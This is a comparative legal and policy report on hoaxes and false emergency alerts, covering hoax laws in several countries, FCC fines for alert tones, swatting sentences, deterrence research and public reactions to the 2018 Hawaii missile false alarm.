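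South Korea has another offence, obstructing business, which people can commit by spreading false facts. But the Supreme Court held in 2009 that official duties are not "business", as *The Criminal Offense of 'Obstruction of Business' in Korea* (2026) explains. The law protects official duties only against assault, intimidation and deception, so a false post that disrupts police work is punishable only if it involves one of those three.

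In 2015, China created a specific offence for people who "seriously disturb social order" by fabricating or deliberately spreading false information about dangerous situations, epidemics, disasters or police incidents, online or in other media. Human Rights Watch (2015), which criticised the wording as vague, says the maximum sentence is seven years if the rumour has serious consequences. China's general offence of obstructing officials is of little use against hoaxes because it usually requires violence or threats (Article 277, *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China*, China Daily, 2020).

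Chinese police can punish less serious cases without a criminal trial. The country's revised law on minor public-order offences, the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国治安管理处罚法* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. Article 29 covers people who deliberately disturb public order by spreading rumours, by falsely reporting dangers, epidemics, disasters or police incidents, or by other means. The normal penalty is five to ten days' detention, and police may add a fine of up to 1,000 yuan.

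The previous version set a maximum fine of 500 yuan and did not mention disasters. Police in Yunnan still used it in October 2025 to fine a man 300 yuan for inventing deaths in a real earthquake, according to Huanqiu's *男子编造地震伤亡虚假信息博流量,被警方依法处罚* (2025). So the new reference to disasters probably clarifies the offence more than it extends it.

The word "deliberately" may give less protection in practice than it appears to. In June 2026, police in Sichuan punished a woman for posting an AI-written story about a knife attack, even though they said she had believed that AI-generated content was truthful (Jiang, 2026, *Police warn of criminal punishment for spreading fake AI-generated content*). Intent was also at issue in the case of Li Wenliang, the doctor whom police reprimanded for warning former classmates about a new virus. A Chinese law professor argued that Li did not intend to spread a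 rumour, even if his message was not exactly accurate (Library of Congress, 2020).

### The laws compared

The table gives the longest period of imprisonment or detention under each law. Most of the laws also allow a fine.

| Law | False information covered | What the sender must know or intend | Must harm occur? | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal hoax statute, 18 USC 1038 | Listed federal crimes, including terrorism and offences with explosives or firearms | Intends to convey false or misleading information | No, but people must have reason to believe it | 5 years; 20 for serious injury; life for death |
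| Texas Penal Code 42.06 | Bombing, fire, offence or other emergency | Knows the report is false or baseless | No, but such a report must ordinarily cause a response, fear or disruption | 1 year; 2 if a school or public service is involved |
| Massachusetts chapter 269, section 14B | Any false information given to a 911 centre | Acts wilfully and maliciously; knows or has reason to know it is false | Yes: a needless or misdirected dispatch | 2½ years; 10 for a repeat offence |
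| UK Online Safety Act, section 179 | Any | Knows it is false; intends non-trivial harm to the audience | No | 6 months |
| UK Criminal Law Act 1977, section 51 | Presence of a bomb or similar object | Knows or believes it is false; intends someone to believe it | No | 7 years |
| Singapore, section 14D | Any message sent by telecommunications | Knows it is false or fabricated | No | 3 years |
| South Korea, Article 137 | Any deception that affects official duties | Deceives intentionally | Yes: obstruction of a specific duty | 5 years |
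| China, criminal offence | Dangers, epidemics, disasters and police incidents | Fabricates and spreads it, or spreads it knowingly | Yes: serious disturbance of social order | 7 years |
| China, administrative offence | Rumours and false reports of similar events | Acts deliberately | Yes: disturbance of public order | 10 days |

### Knowledge, intention and foreseeability

Most of these laws require the sender to know that the information is false. The Massachusetts phrase "reason to know" could also cover someone who ignored an obvious sign of fakery, such as an image generator's watermark on a clip, but prosecutors would still have to prove malice, which would protect most careless people. The British bomb-hoax offence also covers people who only believe that their information is false. Without this wording, it might not cover a caller who has never been inside a station and so cannot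 strictly know that it contains no bomb.

The laws differ more over what the sender must want or expect to happen. A student who posts the dam clip purely for laughs has probably not committed the section 179 offence in England. In Texas the student could be guilty even if they expected nobody to believe it, because a report of a bursting dam would ordinarily bring out emergency crews. The student's expectations would not matter in Singapore either.

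The Texas test is similar to the foreseeability test in the broadcast hoax rule but easier to meet, because a prosecutor has to show only what such a report would ordinarily do and doesn't have to prove its actual effects.

Requiring intent to harm protects people who are merely foolish from prosecution. But it also excludes many AI hoaxes made as jokes or for attention, like the TikTok pranks about homeless intruders, because their makers meant no harm. An objective test of likely consequences suits these cases better. Honest mistakes would still not be crimes, as long as prosecutors must also prove that the sender knew the content was false.

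### Actual and likely harm

Requiring actual harm gives prosecutors something concrete to prove, such as an entry in a dispatch log, and keeps jokes that caused no harm out of court. But it also gives section 14B in Massachusetts the same weakness as the broadcast hoax rule, because a hoaxer can escape liability if a dispatcher spots the hoax and sends nobody.

The US Congress considered both approaches after the anthrax letters of 2001. The *Anti-Hoax Terrorism Act of 2001*, as first introduced, applied only to a hoax that "causes an emergency response by governmental agencies". The amended version in *House Report 107-306* dropped that condition and required instead that people might reasonably believe the information. The statute Congress passed in 2004 took the same approach as the amended version. Someone who posts a believable fake video of an anthrax attack can therefore be guilty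 under that statute even if the police dismiss the video immediately.

Actual harm still affects the sentence under the federal statute, which sets higher maximums for hoaxes that result in injury or death. This seems a sensible compromise. Two people who post equally dangerous hoaxes are both guilty, but the one whose hoax leads to a death could receive a much longer sentence.

### Closed lists and escaped animals

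Suppose someone generates a picture of a leopard walking past a primary school and posts it as real. Armed officers search nearby gardens for six hours, a police helicopter circles overhead, and the school keeps 300 children indoors. The picture diverts police just as a bomb hoax would, but the federal hoax statute does not apply, because it covers only hoaxes about the crimes it lists, and a loose leopard is not one of them. If the picture had shown a man planting a bomb at the school gate and drawn the same police response, the person who posted it could have faced five years in prison.

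The British bomb-hoax offence would not cover the leopard picture. Section 179 would apply only if the poster meant to harm people who saw it. Prosecutors in England and Wales could instead use the offence of wasting police time, which covers knowingly false reports that raise fears for people's safety but carries a maximum sentence of six months in prison. Even if a television station aired the picture, the broadcast hoax rule might not apply, because the picture shows no crime and one leopard may not count as a "disaster".

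Laws without a closed list cover the leopard picture more easily. In Texas, a leopard is an "other emergency", and the picture would ordinarily bring out the police. In South Korea, the six-hour search would be strong evidence of obstruction. In Singapore, the poster would commit the offence by sending the picture, and the man accused over the AI crocodile there was charged after a similar search. Although China's law has a list, it is long, and "dangerous situations" would probably include a leopard near a school.

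A closed list makes clear what people may not say, and it limits severe penalties to hoaxes about the most frightening crimes. But legislators tend to notice an omission only after somebody exploits it. The British offence of 1977 dealt with bombs, so Parliament created a new offence for fake poisons and germs in the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001*. The official notes to that Act describe the 1977 offence as limited to things likely to explode or ignite.

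AI probably makes such gaps more important. A bomb hoax does not need a picture, because bombs are usually hidden and a phone call is enough to empty a building. Fires, floods and escaped animals are visible, so people who hear about one may want to see it before they believe it, and an image generator can produce a fake picture in seconds. AI therefore helps hoaxers most with the kinds of emergency that lists of terrorist and explosives offences leave out.

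Singapore's law covers every falsehood, which solves this problem but makes many harmless lies technically criminal and relies on prosecutors to ignore them. The Texas wording is a better model because it covers any kind of emergency, but only if the report would ordinarily cause a response, fear or disruption. This test leaves some uncertainty, since a jury would have to decide, for example, how police ordinarily respond to a photograph of a leopard.

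## How often are false alarms and hoaxes punished?

The FCC does not appear to have fined anyone under the broadcast hoax rule since adopting it in 1992, but it has repeatedly fined television and radio companies for playing emergency alert tones in comedy, drama and advertising. Courts have sentenced some swatters to years in prison, but American agencies record hoax calls so inconsistently that nobody knows what share of the callers police catch.

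### The broadcast hoax rule since 1992

Web searches turn up no fine under the FCC's hoax rule, although the agency's database could contain a small case. Just Security's *Broadcasters and Trump's False Information on Coronavirus*, a legal analysis from 2020, concludes that stations have seldom been accused of violating the rule and that the FCC has found violations even more rarely. Oxenford nevertheless tells stations to expect a fine if they break it.

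The FCC (2020) told Free Press that it had applied the hoax rule "narrowly". The three examples it gave, the hoaxes at KSHE, KROQ and WALE, all happened before the rule existed. *NAL Watch* (Mishkind, 2026), a selective log of FCC enforcement, lists dozens of cases between September 2024 and September 2026, over matters such as unpaid fees, unlit towers and unlicensed transmitters. None involves the hoax rule, even though Carr threatened broadcasters over "hoaxes" in March 2026.

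The FCC decided one hoax complaint in favour of the station, WSKQ in New York. Radio Ink reported that opponents of the station's licence renewals accused it in 2006 and 2014 of airing indecent material and breaking the hoax rule. In March 2016 the FCC found no violation of the hoax rule, and its Media Bureau later upheld that finding on appeal. WSKQ agreed to pay $10,000 only over the indecency complaint, according to Next TV's *FCC Rules WSKQ-FM Radio Broadcast Was Indecent*.

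The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2010) had already proposed fining the same station, WSKQ, $16,000 under a different rule, for broadcasting a phone call without first telling the person who answered. iMediaEthics' *NYC Spanish Radio Fined by FCC for Prank Call* describes what appears to be the same call, in which an employee posed as a hospital worker and told a woman that her husband had died after a motorcycle accident. The FCC only had to show that the station had given no notice, whereas the hoax rule would have required it to treat one man's accident as a catastrophe and one family's distress as substantial public harm.

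### Fines for playing alert tones

The alert signal rule has a much longer enforcement record. The table lists seven penalties. The 2019 amounts come from the news site AllOnGeorgia and Radio Online's *FCC Settles Investigations Over the Misuse of EAS Tones*. The 2024 amounts come from Pillsbury's *FCC Enforcement Monitor* (2024) and TV Technology's *FCC Fines Paramount Global $244,952 for Emergency Alert Violations*. The other two come from the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2023) and *Order* (2025).

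| Year | Company | Amount | Where the tones appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | ABC | $395,000 | An episode of *Jimmy Kimmel Live!* |
| 2019 | AMC Networks | $104,000 | An episode of the zombie drama *The Walking Dead*, transmitted eight times |
| 2019 | Owner of the radio stations KDAY and KDEY-FM | $67,000 | A promotion broadcast 139 times across the two stations |
| 2023 | Fox | $504,000 | A comic promotion for an American football game |
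| 2024 | ESPN | $146,976 (proposed) | Six promotional spots |
| 2024 | Paramount | $244,952 | *Entertainment Tonight*, a CBS radio newscast and an episode of *Young Sheldon* |
| 2025 | American Public Media Group | $86,400 | A BBC radio programme about a tornado |

Local stations have faced smaller penalties. The FCC proposed a $20,000 fine for a comedy sketch on WNEW-FM in New York, according to Radio Online's *FCC Issues $20,000 NAL to WNEW/New York Over EAS Tones*. Station owner Tegna paid $55,000 over a football promotion in Jacksonville, Florida, according to Next TV's *Tegna to Pay $55,000 to Settle FCC EAS Violation*.

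The amount paid can be much smaller than the proposed fine. Mishkind records that a Texas television station facing a proposed fine of $369,190 settled for $27,000 in August 2026. That case involved missed nationwide alert tests, not false tones. The most recent tone penalty in the log is from December 2025.

The Fox case shows how little the FCC has to prove. In November 2021 Fox aired a short comic ad containing about three seconds of the alert system's attention signal, which its staff had taken from a YouTube video. Eighteen of Fox's own stations and 190 affiliates broadcast the ad. Fox admitted using the signal when there was no emergency or test, which was enough to establish a violation. The FCC said the comic tone made no difference, and it did not need to show that Fox meant to deceive anyone. A violation is "willful" if the company did the act deliberately, even if it did not intend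 to break the law.

The FCC started from a base fine of $8,000 for each of Fox's 18 stations, or $144,000. It raised the total to $504,000 because of the size of Fox's audience, the use of the signal to promote its own programmes, and its separate distribution of the clip to affiliates and radio channels. It was too late to fine Fox for that distribution itself, but the FCC could still consider it when setting the amount. Harm can also increase a fine, but it is not part of the violation. Fox paid the fine, according to the FCC.

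The tornado programme was an episode of the BBC's *Witness History*, not a joke, and it included alert tones and parts of a tornado warning. American Public Media distributed it in the United States, where it aired in May 2023 on 46 stations owned by the group and about 500 others. The group agreed to pay and to train its staff, although the BBC had made the programme. A distributor can therefore be liable for alert tones in someone else's work even if it told the audience nothing false.

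On 4 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the FCC can issue fines without violating the constitutional right to a jury trial, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). The ruling removed one threat to these penalties. It applies to the FCC's fining power in general, so it would also help the agency if it ever tried to use the hoax rule.

### Is a rule without a harm element easier to enforce?

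The obvious explanation for the difference is that the FCC does not have to prove harm under the alert signal rule. Under the hoax rule, a case over the Fox advertisement would fail if nobody had fled or called the police, even if three seconds of sound could count as a false report of a catastrophe. The FCC seems to have wanted a simpler rule. When it adopted the alert signal rule in 1994, it acknowledged existing laws against false distress signals and broadcast hoaxes, but said it needed a "more specific" rule.

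The WSKQ and KSHE cases also support this explanation. The FCC rejected the hoax complaint against WSKQ but proposed a fine under a rule that did not require harm, and it fined KSHE under the ban on false distress signals. However, these rules differ from the hoax rule in several ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the harm requirement.

The alert signal rule applies to more companies than the hoax rule, which does not cover cable networks such as ESPN and AMC. Alert signal violations are also easier to discover. Companies that carry alerts must report their own false ones, recordings preserve the evidence, and the tones can set off equipment at other stations. In the Fox case, several affiliates contacted the network about the clip, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency emailed the FCC on the day of the broadcast. The FCC might learn of a radio hoax only if a listener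 or police force complained.

Misuse of alert tones may also be punished more often because it is more common than hoaxes. A producer can add a tone for dramatic effect without thinking, but a presenter has to invent a disaster deliberately. The absence of fines for hoaxes could also mean that the hoax rule worked and stations stopped staging serious ones. But broadcasters argued in 1991 that such hoaxes were already rare, so their continued rarity would not prove that the rule had deterred anybody.

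The FCC is also more cautious about free speech when it has to judge whether a broadcast is true. It told Free Press that it would not act as an "arbiter of truth in journalism". It doesn't have to judge truth to check whether a soundtrack contains tones at 853 and 960 hertz.

The evidence therefore suggests that rules are easier to enforce when they depend on a few recorded facts than when they depend on what someone knew, what they could foresee and what happened as a result. Dropping the harm requirement from the hoax rule would make some cases easier, including the failed dam prank, but the FCC would still have to prove that the station knew its story was false.

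The simpler rule also has a drawback, because it punishes a documentary about a tornado and a convincing fake warning under the same provision and distinguishes them only by the size of the fine. The FCC defends this by arguing that repeated misuse might lead people to ignore the tones, and that the data coded into them might trigger false alerts or block real ones. That justification works for a sound with one official purpose, but a ban on every realistic picture of a fire would be much harder to defend.

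### Prison sentences for swatting

American prosecutors have won long sentences when a hoax killed somebody or when one person made many calls. In December 2017, Tyler Barriss called the authorities in Wichita, Kansas, from Los Angeles and falsely claimed to have shot his father and taken hostages. A police officer shot and killed Andrew Finch, who lived at the address Barriss gave and had nothing to do with the online gaming dispute behind the call. Barriss pleaded guilty to 51 federal charges and was sentenced in 2019 to 20 years in prison. The gamer who recruited him received 15 months.

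Alan Filion, a Californian teenager, made more than 375 swatting and other threatening calls between August 2022 and January 2024, according to the US Justice Department. He received four years in prison in February 2025, less than four days for each call. He pleaded guilty to making interstate threats, not to the federal hoax offence in section 1038, so a count of section 1038 convictions would omit one of the most prolific swatters caught so far.

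These cases show that courts are willing to impose serious sentences. They are weak evidence of the risk an ordinary hoaxer faces, because prosecutors and journalists pay most attention to the worst offenders.

### Incidents without a count of arrests

The best recent figures on swatting come from emergency call centres. The Public Safety Threat Alliance's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026) describes a survey conducted with APCO International, an association of emergency communications professionals, between December 2025 and January 2026. Of 766 respondents, 641 had dealt with at least one swatting incident in the previous year, 65 had dealt with none, and 60 could not track the number.

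Of the affected respondents, 473 reported one to five incidents, 100 reported six to ten, and 68 reported more than ten. Taking the lowest number in each range gives at least 1,821 incidents, although two centres might have counted the same incident. The survey was voluntary, and centres that had experienced swatting may have been more likely to answer, so the results do not show how common swatting is across the country.

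The survey did not count arrests or convictions. After an incident, 598 respondents told local investigators, but only 152 notified the FBI and 99 notified state homeland security teams. No outside body tracked the incidents of 277 respondents. Agencies also lack a common definition of swatting, and many record it under headings such as "false alarm" or "misuse of emergency lines".

This makes it impossible to calculate an arrest rate from national figures. It also makes arrests less likely. Suppose someone makes hoax calls about schools in five neighbouring counties on the same morning. Each sheriff might open a minor local case and close it when the leads run out, without learning that four others have the same evidence. Together the five calls might justify a federal investigation. In the survey, 445 respondents wanted a national database that would help connect such cases.

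The FBI updated its public warning about swatting in August 2026. It said the targets had shifted from private individuals, often people the caller had a grudge against, to schools, hospitals, places of worship, transport centres and government buildings. It linked the recent incidents to a larger coordinated effort to target several places at once. The notice contains no count of incidents or arrests.

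The change in targets may make callers harder to identify. A rival from an online game may be able to tell the police who has been threatening them, but a hospital chosen because it will attract attention may have no connection with the caller.

### First cases under the UK's false communications offence

One of the earliest convictions under section 179 of the Online Safety Act arose from the riots that followed the murder of three girls in Southport, England, in July 2024. A 25-year-old man in Derby broadcast a TikTok video in which he pretended to be running from rioters. He told police it was a joke, but pleaded guilty and was sentenced in August to three months in prison. Because he admitted the offence, the court did not have to decide whether someone who posts a fake as a joke has the intention that section 179 requires.

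In another case from the same weeks, Cheshire Police arrested a 55-year-old woman over a post that gave a false name for the Southport attacker. The suspected offences included false communications. In September the police said they would take no further action, citing insufficient evidence. The name was false and had spread widely, but a section 179 offence also requires proof of what the sender knew and intended when she posted it.

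### Why hoaxers escape punishment

Investigators often cannot identify the caller, or find that the caller is abroad. The FBI lists a origin outside the United States as one sign of a swatting call. Foreign callers can sometimes be prosecuted. Romania extradited a leader of an international swatting group to the United States in 2024, and he pleaded guilty the following year. But extradition takes time, and few police forces would request it over a call that emptied one school for an hour.

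Many hoaxers are children. Filion was 16 when he began, and Florida prosecutors charged him as an adult. A typical pupil who makes one false report is more likely to face school discipline or a juvenile court, where adult maximum sentences have little relevance. These cases may leave no public conviction for researchers to count, so the lack of one does not prove that the child went unpunished.

It is harder to prove that someone knew a claim was false when they posted it publicly than when they phoned it in. A caller who confesses to the police about a shooting that never happened can hardly claim to have been mistaken, but someone who posts a rumour about a shooting can say they believed it. The police may be unable to disprove that unless they find a message admitting the lie. The same problem would arise in the dam example if the valley resident claimed to have found the clip online.

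Many hoaxes also do too little damage to justify the effort. If a dispatcher recognises a false report and sends nobody, a busy call centre may just record a false alarm. The Public Safety Threat Alliance reports that short-staffed centres often fail to keep detailed records after an incident. Those records might have shown, for example, that the same person had made twenty hoax reports.

Delays can protect companies too. The FCC took 14 months to propose a fine for the Fox advertisement. By then, it could no longer penalise Fox for distributing the advertisement to affiliates. American Public Media settled more than two and a half years after its tornado broadcast.

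### Would heavier sentences deter hoaxers?

On 1 May 2026, after a bomb threat at a high school in East Lansing, Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, asked the state legislature for stricter penalties. Her office's *AG Nessel Calls for Stricter Laws Following East Lansing High School Swatting* (2026) lists the current maximum sentences for a false report of a crime: 93 days in jail if nobody is hurt, five years if the report causes physical injury, ten years if it causes serious impairment and 15 years if it causes a death.

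Ninety-three days seems short for a hoax that sends armed officers into a classroom, but the same announcement lists Michigan maximums of four years in prison for a bomb threat and 20 for communicating a threat of terrorism. The case for reform is strongest for false reports that involve neither a bomb nor a threat, such as an invented hostage situation at a neighbour's house.

Research on other crimes gives little reason to expect that longer sentences alone would stop many hoaxes. In a 2013 review of deterrence research, Daniel Nagin concluded that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. He found little evidence that lengthening already long sentences deters enough crime to justify the cost. His review did not test hoaxes, and a teenager showing off to friends online may weigh risks differently from a burglar. But such a teenager probably wouldn't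 know whether the maximum sentence was four years or eight.

If the police caught one swatter in fifty and each one caught served two years, the average punishment per swatter would be about two weeks. Doubling either the sentence or the number of arrests would raise that to about four weeks. Nagin's findings suggest that the extra arrests would deter more people than the longer sentences would. The arrests would also stop more callers before they could make another hoax call. So a shared database of hoax calls might do more good than another increase in the maximum sentence.

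Long sentences can still be useful for persistent offenders, because someone in prison has much less opportunity to make hoax calls. They can also reflect the seriousness of a hoax that leads to a death. But punishment does not reliably change persistent offenders. Barriss had already served time in jail for bomb hoaxes against a Los Angeles television station when he made the call that led to Finch's death.

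Companies that misuse alert tones face a higher risk of detection, yet some have done it repeatedly. The FCC had already penalised ESPN twice when it proposed the 2024 fine. Small penalties may be part of the reason. Fox reported revenue of $4.44 billion for the quarter in which its advertisement aired, so its $504,000 fine equalled about 15 minutes of revenue.

Fox's advertising guidelines already banned the tones "under any circumstances", but the company admitted that the people who made and reviewed the clip did not fully understand its policy. A larger fine would not have deterred employees who didn't realise they were breaking a rule, although it might have persuaded their managers to train them. The FCC's settlement with American Public Media requires such training every year and a checklist for staff.

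## How do people react to a false emergency alert?

Most people who receive a believable false alert look for confirmation, and few panic. But the alert can frighten them for days, jam phone lines and send drivers speeding towards shelter or family. The best evidence comes from Hawaii, where on 13 January 2018 the state's emergency agency told people to take shelter from a ballistic missile that did not exist.

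The Hawaii alert shows how people react to a false emergency that they have good reason to believe, although it does not test a hoax law because it was an official's mistake. Those reactions matter to anyone applying a hoax rule, because harm is foreseeable only if people react in fairly predictable ways.

### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

North Korea tested several long-range missiles in 2017, and the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency had been rehearsing how it would respond to a missile. Staff at the agency's warning centre had practised the missile checklist 26 times, according to the state's inquiry, Oliveira's *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (2018).

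At 8:06 that Saturday morning, as the night shift handed over to the day shift, one of the night staff rang the centre and played a recording that imitated a warning from the US military's Pacific Command. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but McGinnis (2018), an FCC official, told senators in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* that it also included the words "this is not a drill", which came from the script for a real attack. The day supervisor had not realised that the drill would involve the day shift, and was out of the room.

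One employee said later that he had heard "this is not a drill" but not the word "exercise". He opened a menu that offered "test missile alert" and "missile alert", chose the second and clicked "yes" to confirm. Officials at first said that he had pressed the wrong button. But the FCC concluded that he had believed the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. If so, he sent the alert on purpose but did not know it was false, and he would not have broken a law against knowingly spreading false warnings.

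At 8:07, phones across the state displayed "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL." Television and radio stations carried a longer version advising drivers to pull over and shelter in a building or lie on the floor.

Staff at the centre realised the mistake almost immediately. By 8:10 they had told the counties, the Honolulu police and the head of the state's defence department that there was no missile. At 8:13 they cancelled the alert, which stopped it from reaching more phones, but people who had already received it saw nothing new. The agency first corrected the alert publicly on Twitter at 8:20, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. It did not send a correction to phones through the alert system until 8:45.

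Much of the delay was avoidable. Nobody had prepared a false-alarm message, and managers wrongly believed they had to consult the Federal Emergency Management Agency before sending one. In a wider review for the governor, *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report*, Hara (2018) found that the checklist had no step for telling the state agency's press officer. According to Oliveira, the state agency's planners had already noticed that the checklist needed an all-clear message.

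After the false missile alert, Hawaii suspended missile drills and required two people to approve every test and every real alert, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018). The state also added a ready-made false-alarm message to its alert software. Oliveira recommended ending drills during shift changes and adding a confirmation box that named the alert about to go out. McGinnis said agencies should correct a false alert over the same systems that carried it. In July 2018, the FCC told companies that carry alerts to report false ones.

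### Looking for confirmation

In a survey about the Hawaii alert, 28% of respondents said they had initially believed it, 45% had been unsure and 27% had not believed it. The figures come from *THIS IS NOT A DRILL* (Ling and Oppegaard, 2021), a study of how 418 people used their phones that morning. 73% of respondents had looked for confirmation from another source. They all answered after learning that there was no missile, so some may have remembered more doubt than they had felt.

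Disaster researchers use the term "milling" for seeking confirmation from other people and sources before acting on a warning. *Death was not in the agenda for the day* (DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues, 2019) also reports milling, based on a survey with multiple-choice and open questions. Respondents had searched for more information about the threat and watched other people do the same. Some described fatalism during the alert, and some described symptoms of traumatic stress afterwards.

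DeYoung and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media and email, so their findings may not apply to the whole state. For example, people who rarely use social media were less likely to hear about the survey.

Jennifer Trivedi, a researcher at the University of Delaware, arrived in Hawaii two days after the alert to interview people about it. Many said they had been frightened, but the most common reaction was confusion. Her team interviewed more than 80 residents and tourists, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, and more of them than she expected had checked other sources to confirm the alert. Many did not know where to find a shelter or whether there were any.

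Murthy, Krishna and colleagues (2019), researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), avoided the problem of faulty memory by studying what people wrote on Twitter during the alert. In *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, they found 127,125 relevant tweets from that morning. Removing retweets and quote tweets left 5,880 original tweets from the 38 minutes before the correction and 8,650 from the 38 minutes after it.

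Before the correction, people on Twitter tried to understand the alert, passed it on, expressed fear and asked whether it was real. One person asked where the news coverage was. After the correction, they blamed the agency, said they had not known how to shelter from a missile and asked how they could trust the next warning.

The CDC team did not publish a count for each theme, so its study cannot show whether more people doubted the alert or were terrified by it. The search terms did not limit the results to Hawaii, so some tweets may have come from people thousands of miles away. The researchers also removed retweets, and so left out much of the sharing.

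These studies all have serious weaknesses, though different ones. The surveys and interviews relied on memory, unlike the tweets, but people were checking the alert in all of them. This checking, or milling, is therefore the best-supported finding about behaviour in Hawaii.

Checking did not always give people the right answer. Some residents discounted the alert because they heard no sirens, but in a few places sirens did sound. One couple got a call from a son in the Hawaii Army National Guard, who told them the threat was real, according to a lawsuit described in CBS News' *Man says Hawaii missile-alert panic caused near-fatal heart attack*.

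### Did people panic?

Officials said the false alert made people panic. Hara wrote that it "confused, panicked, and angered the public", and McGinnis told senators that it caused "widespread panic". But DeYoung saw little panic in her survey.

Part of this disagreement is about the meaning of "panic". Officials and journalists often use the word for any strong fear, whereas disaster researchers usually reserve it for frantic flight with little thought for anyone else. A state legislator told CNN, in an account reproduced by Pocketmags, that he had sat in the bathtub with his children, saying prayers. He may have been terrified, but he had taken his family to a sensible part of the house and stayed there.

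Other people behaved more dangerously. A member of Congress said her husband saw cars going up to 100 miles per hour on a Honolulu-area freeway. Honolulu Civil Beat reported that drivers had parked inside a freeway tunnel. At a gymnastics competition, hundreds of people ran for cover. University students who went to marked fallout shelters found them locked and used classrooms instead.

Ling and Oppegaard found that frantic driving was common and argued that the urge to call loved ones got in the way of taking shelter. In their view, people temporarily cared less about strangers and more about those closest to them. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that everyone stayed calm. But even a father who drives too fast to reach his daughter is acting with a purpose, and much of what people did can be explained by their lack of good options, since they had perhaps 15 minutes and many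 had no idea where to go.

The evidence therefore supports claims of widespread fear and some dangerous behaviour, but not of mass panic as the researchers define it. Nobody appears to have counted crashes or injuries in a way that shows how common the dangerous behaviour was.

### How long the fear lasted

Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver, psychologists at UC Irvine, counted words that express anxiety in 1.2 million tweets by 14,830 people and compared each person's tweets before and after the alert. During the 38-minute alert, expressed anxiety rose by 3.4% every 15 minutes, or roughly 9% in all. For some people it stayed high for at least two days.

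It did not fall as soon as officials corrected the alert, although 35,000 users retweeted the corrections from the agency and a member of Congress for Hawaii. Silver said some people did not know whether to believe them. That seems reasonable, since the same agency had just warned of a missile.

Jones and Silver also grouped people by how anxious their tweets were before the alert. The least anxious group took about 41 hours to settle. The middle group took 23 hours, according to the British Psychological Society. The most anxious group, which was small, expressed less anxiety after the alert than before it. Silver suggested that a brush with death had put their everyday worries into perspective, Medical Xpress (2019) reported.

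Comparing each person's tweets with their earlier ones is a strength of the study, because it did not rely on people's memory of how they normally felt. But counting anxious words is a crude way to measure feelings. A person taking shelter might not tweet at all, and someone who writes "I was so scared" the next day may be describing what happened without still feeling anxious. The fall in anxiety in the most anxious group could also be partly a statistical effect, since people selected at an unusually bad time tend to improve anyway.

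### Effects on health

After receiving a false missile alert, a man who believed he was about to die called his son and daughter to say goodbye, then felt a burning pain in his chest. He had a heart attack that morning, and doctors had to resuscitate him. In his lawsuit, a cardiologist said that the alert was a "substantial contributing factor" and that the man had no known heart disease, according to Fortune (2018). Paramedics also responded to three other incidents that patients or their families blamed on the alert, according to CBS News.

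The timing makes the cardiologist's explanation plausible, but people have heart attacks every day, and a doctor whose opinion supports one side of a lawsuit is not a neutral source. To show that the alert caused extra heart attacks across the state, researchers would have to compare hospital admissions that weekend with those on ordinary weekends.

There does not seem to be a published study of births after the Hawaii alert. The nearest comparison is *Associations of hurricane exposure and forecasting with impaired birth outcomes* (Hochard, Li and Abashidze, 2022). It examined more than 700,000 births in the path of Hurricane Irene, which struck the eastern United States in 2011. Many of the women were in places that prepared for severe damage but did not suffer it. The study found that storm preparations led to delayed and cancelled prenatal appointments, which may have contributed to worse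 birth outcomes.

Those warnings were honest forecasts, and they disrupted services for much longer than 38 minutes, so the hurricane study is only weak evidence about the effects of a brief missile scare. It is more relevant to a hoax that closes a hospital for a day, because missed appointments can harm patients even if they never believed the story.

### Jammed lines

During the Hawaii alert, many calls to 911 did not go through, enquiries overwhelmed civil defence offices, and overloaded data networks kept some people from checking the news online. People reporting other emergencies, such as a stroke or a kitchen fire, would have had the same trouble getting through as callers asking about the missile.

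Phone records from real emergencies suggest that this was not unique to Hawaii. *Collective response of human populations to large-scale emergencies* (2011) examined calls and texts around a bombing, a plane crash, an earthquake and a blackout. Activity near each event rose sharply, then began to fall almost immediately. Most of the increase came from people who would not normally have been using their phones at that time.

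Calls rose immediately when local people saw or felt the event. They rose slightly later for the plane crash, which happened in an unpopulated area without witnesses. A fake emergency on social media has no real witnesses either, so the timing of the first calls would depend on how quickly the post spread.

### Connecticut, Guam and the Martians

On 1 February 2005, Connecticut officials accidentally sent an emergency message ordering the evacuation of the entire state. It interrupted television and radio programmes, but the state police said they received no calls about it. A false official alert can therefore cause very little trouble, although the one in Hawaii caused a lot.

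Unlike Hawaii's message, the one in Connecticut did not reach people on their phones. It told more than three million people to leave the state without naming any danger that would justify leaving, whereas Hawaii's named a threat that had been in the news for months. Connecticut residents may have looked out of the window, changed the channel and decided that somebody had made a mistake, but calls to one police force are a poor measure of what everybody did.

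Just after midnight on 15 August 2017, two radio stations in Guam accidentally broadcast a "civil danger warning", days after North Korea had threatened to fire missiles into the sea nearby. The warning did not say what the danger was. Worried residents rang the authorities, who explained that it was an unauthorised test. There were no reports of large numbers of people fleeing, but many would have been asleep, so this is only weak evidence that residents stayed calm.

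Three days after Hawaii's false alert, the Japanese broadcaster NHK mistakenly told about 300,000 users of its news service that North Korea appeared to have launched a missile. NHK corrected the message within five minutes, and the public reaction was milder than in Hawaii. The fast correction probably helped, although the smaller audience may have mattered too.

The famous panic over Orson Welles's 1938 *War of the Worlds* broadcast may have been much smaller than people remember. Newspapers reported mass hysteria, and the psychologist Hadley Cantril supported that account in *The Invasion from Mars* (1940). He estimated that six million people heard the programme. In a poll taken about six weeks after the broadcast, 28% of listeners said they had thought it was news, and 70% of those said it had frightened or disturbed them, which works out at about 1.2 million people.

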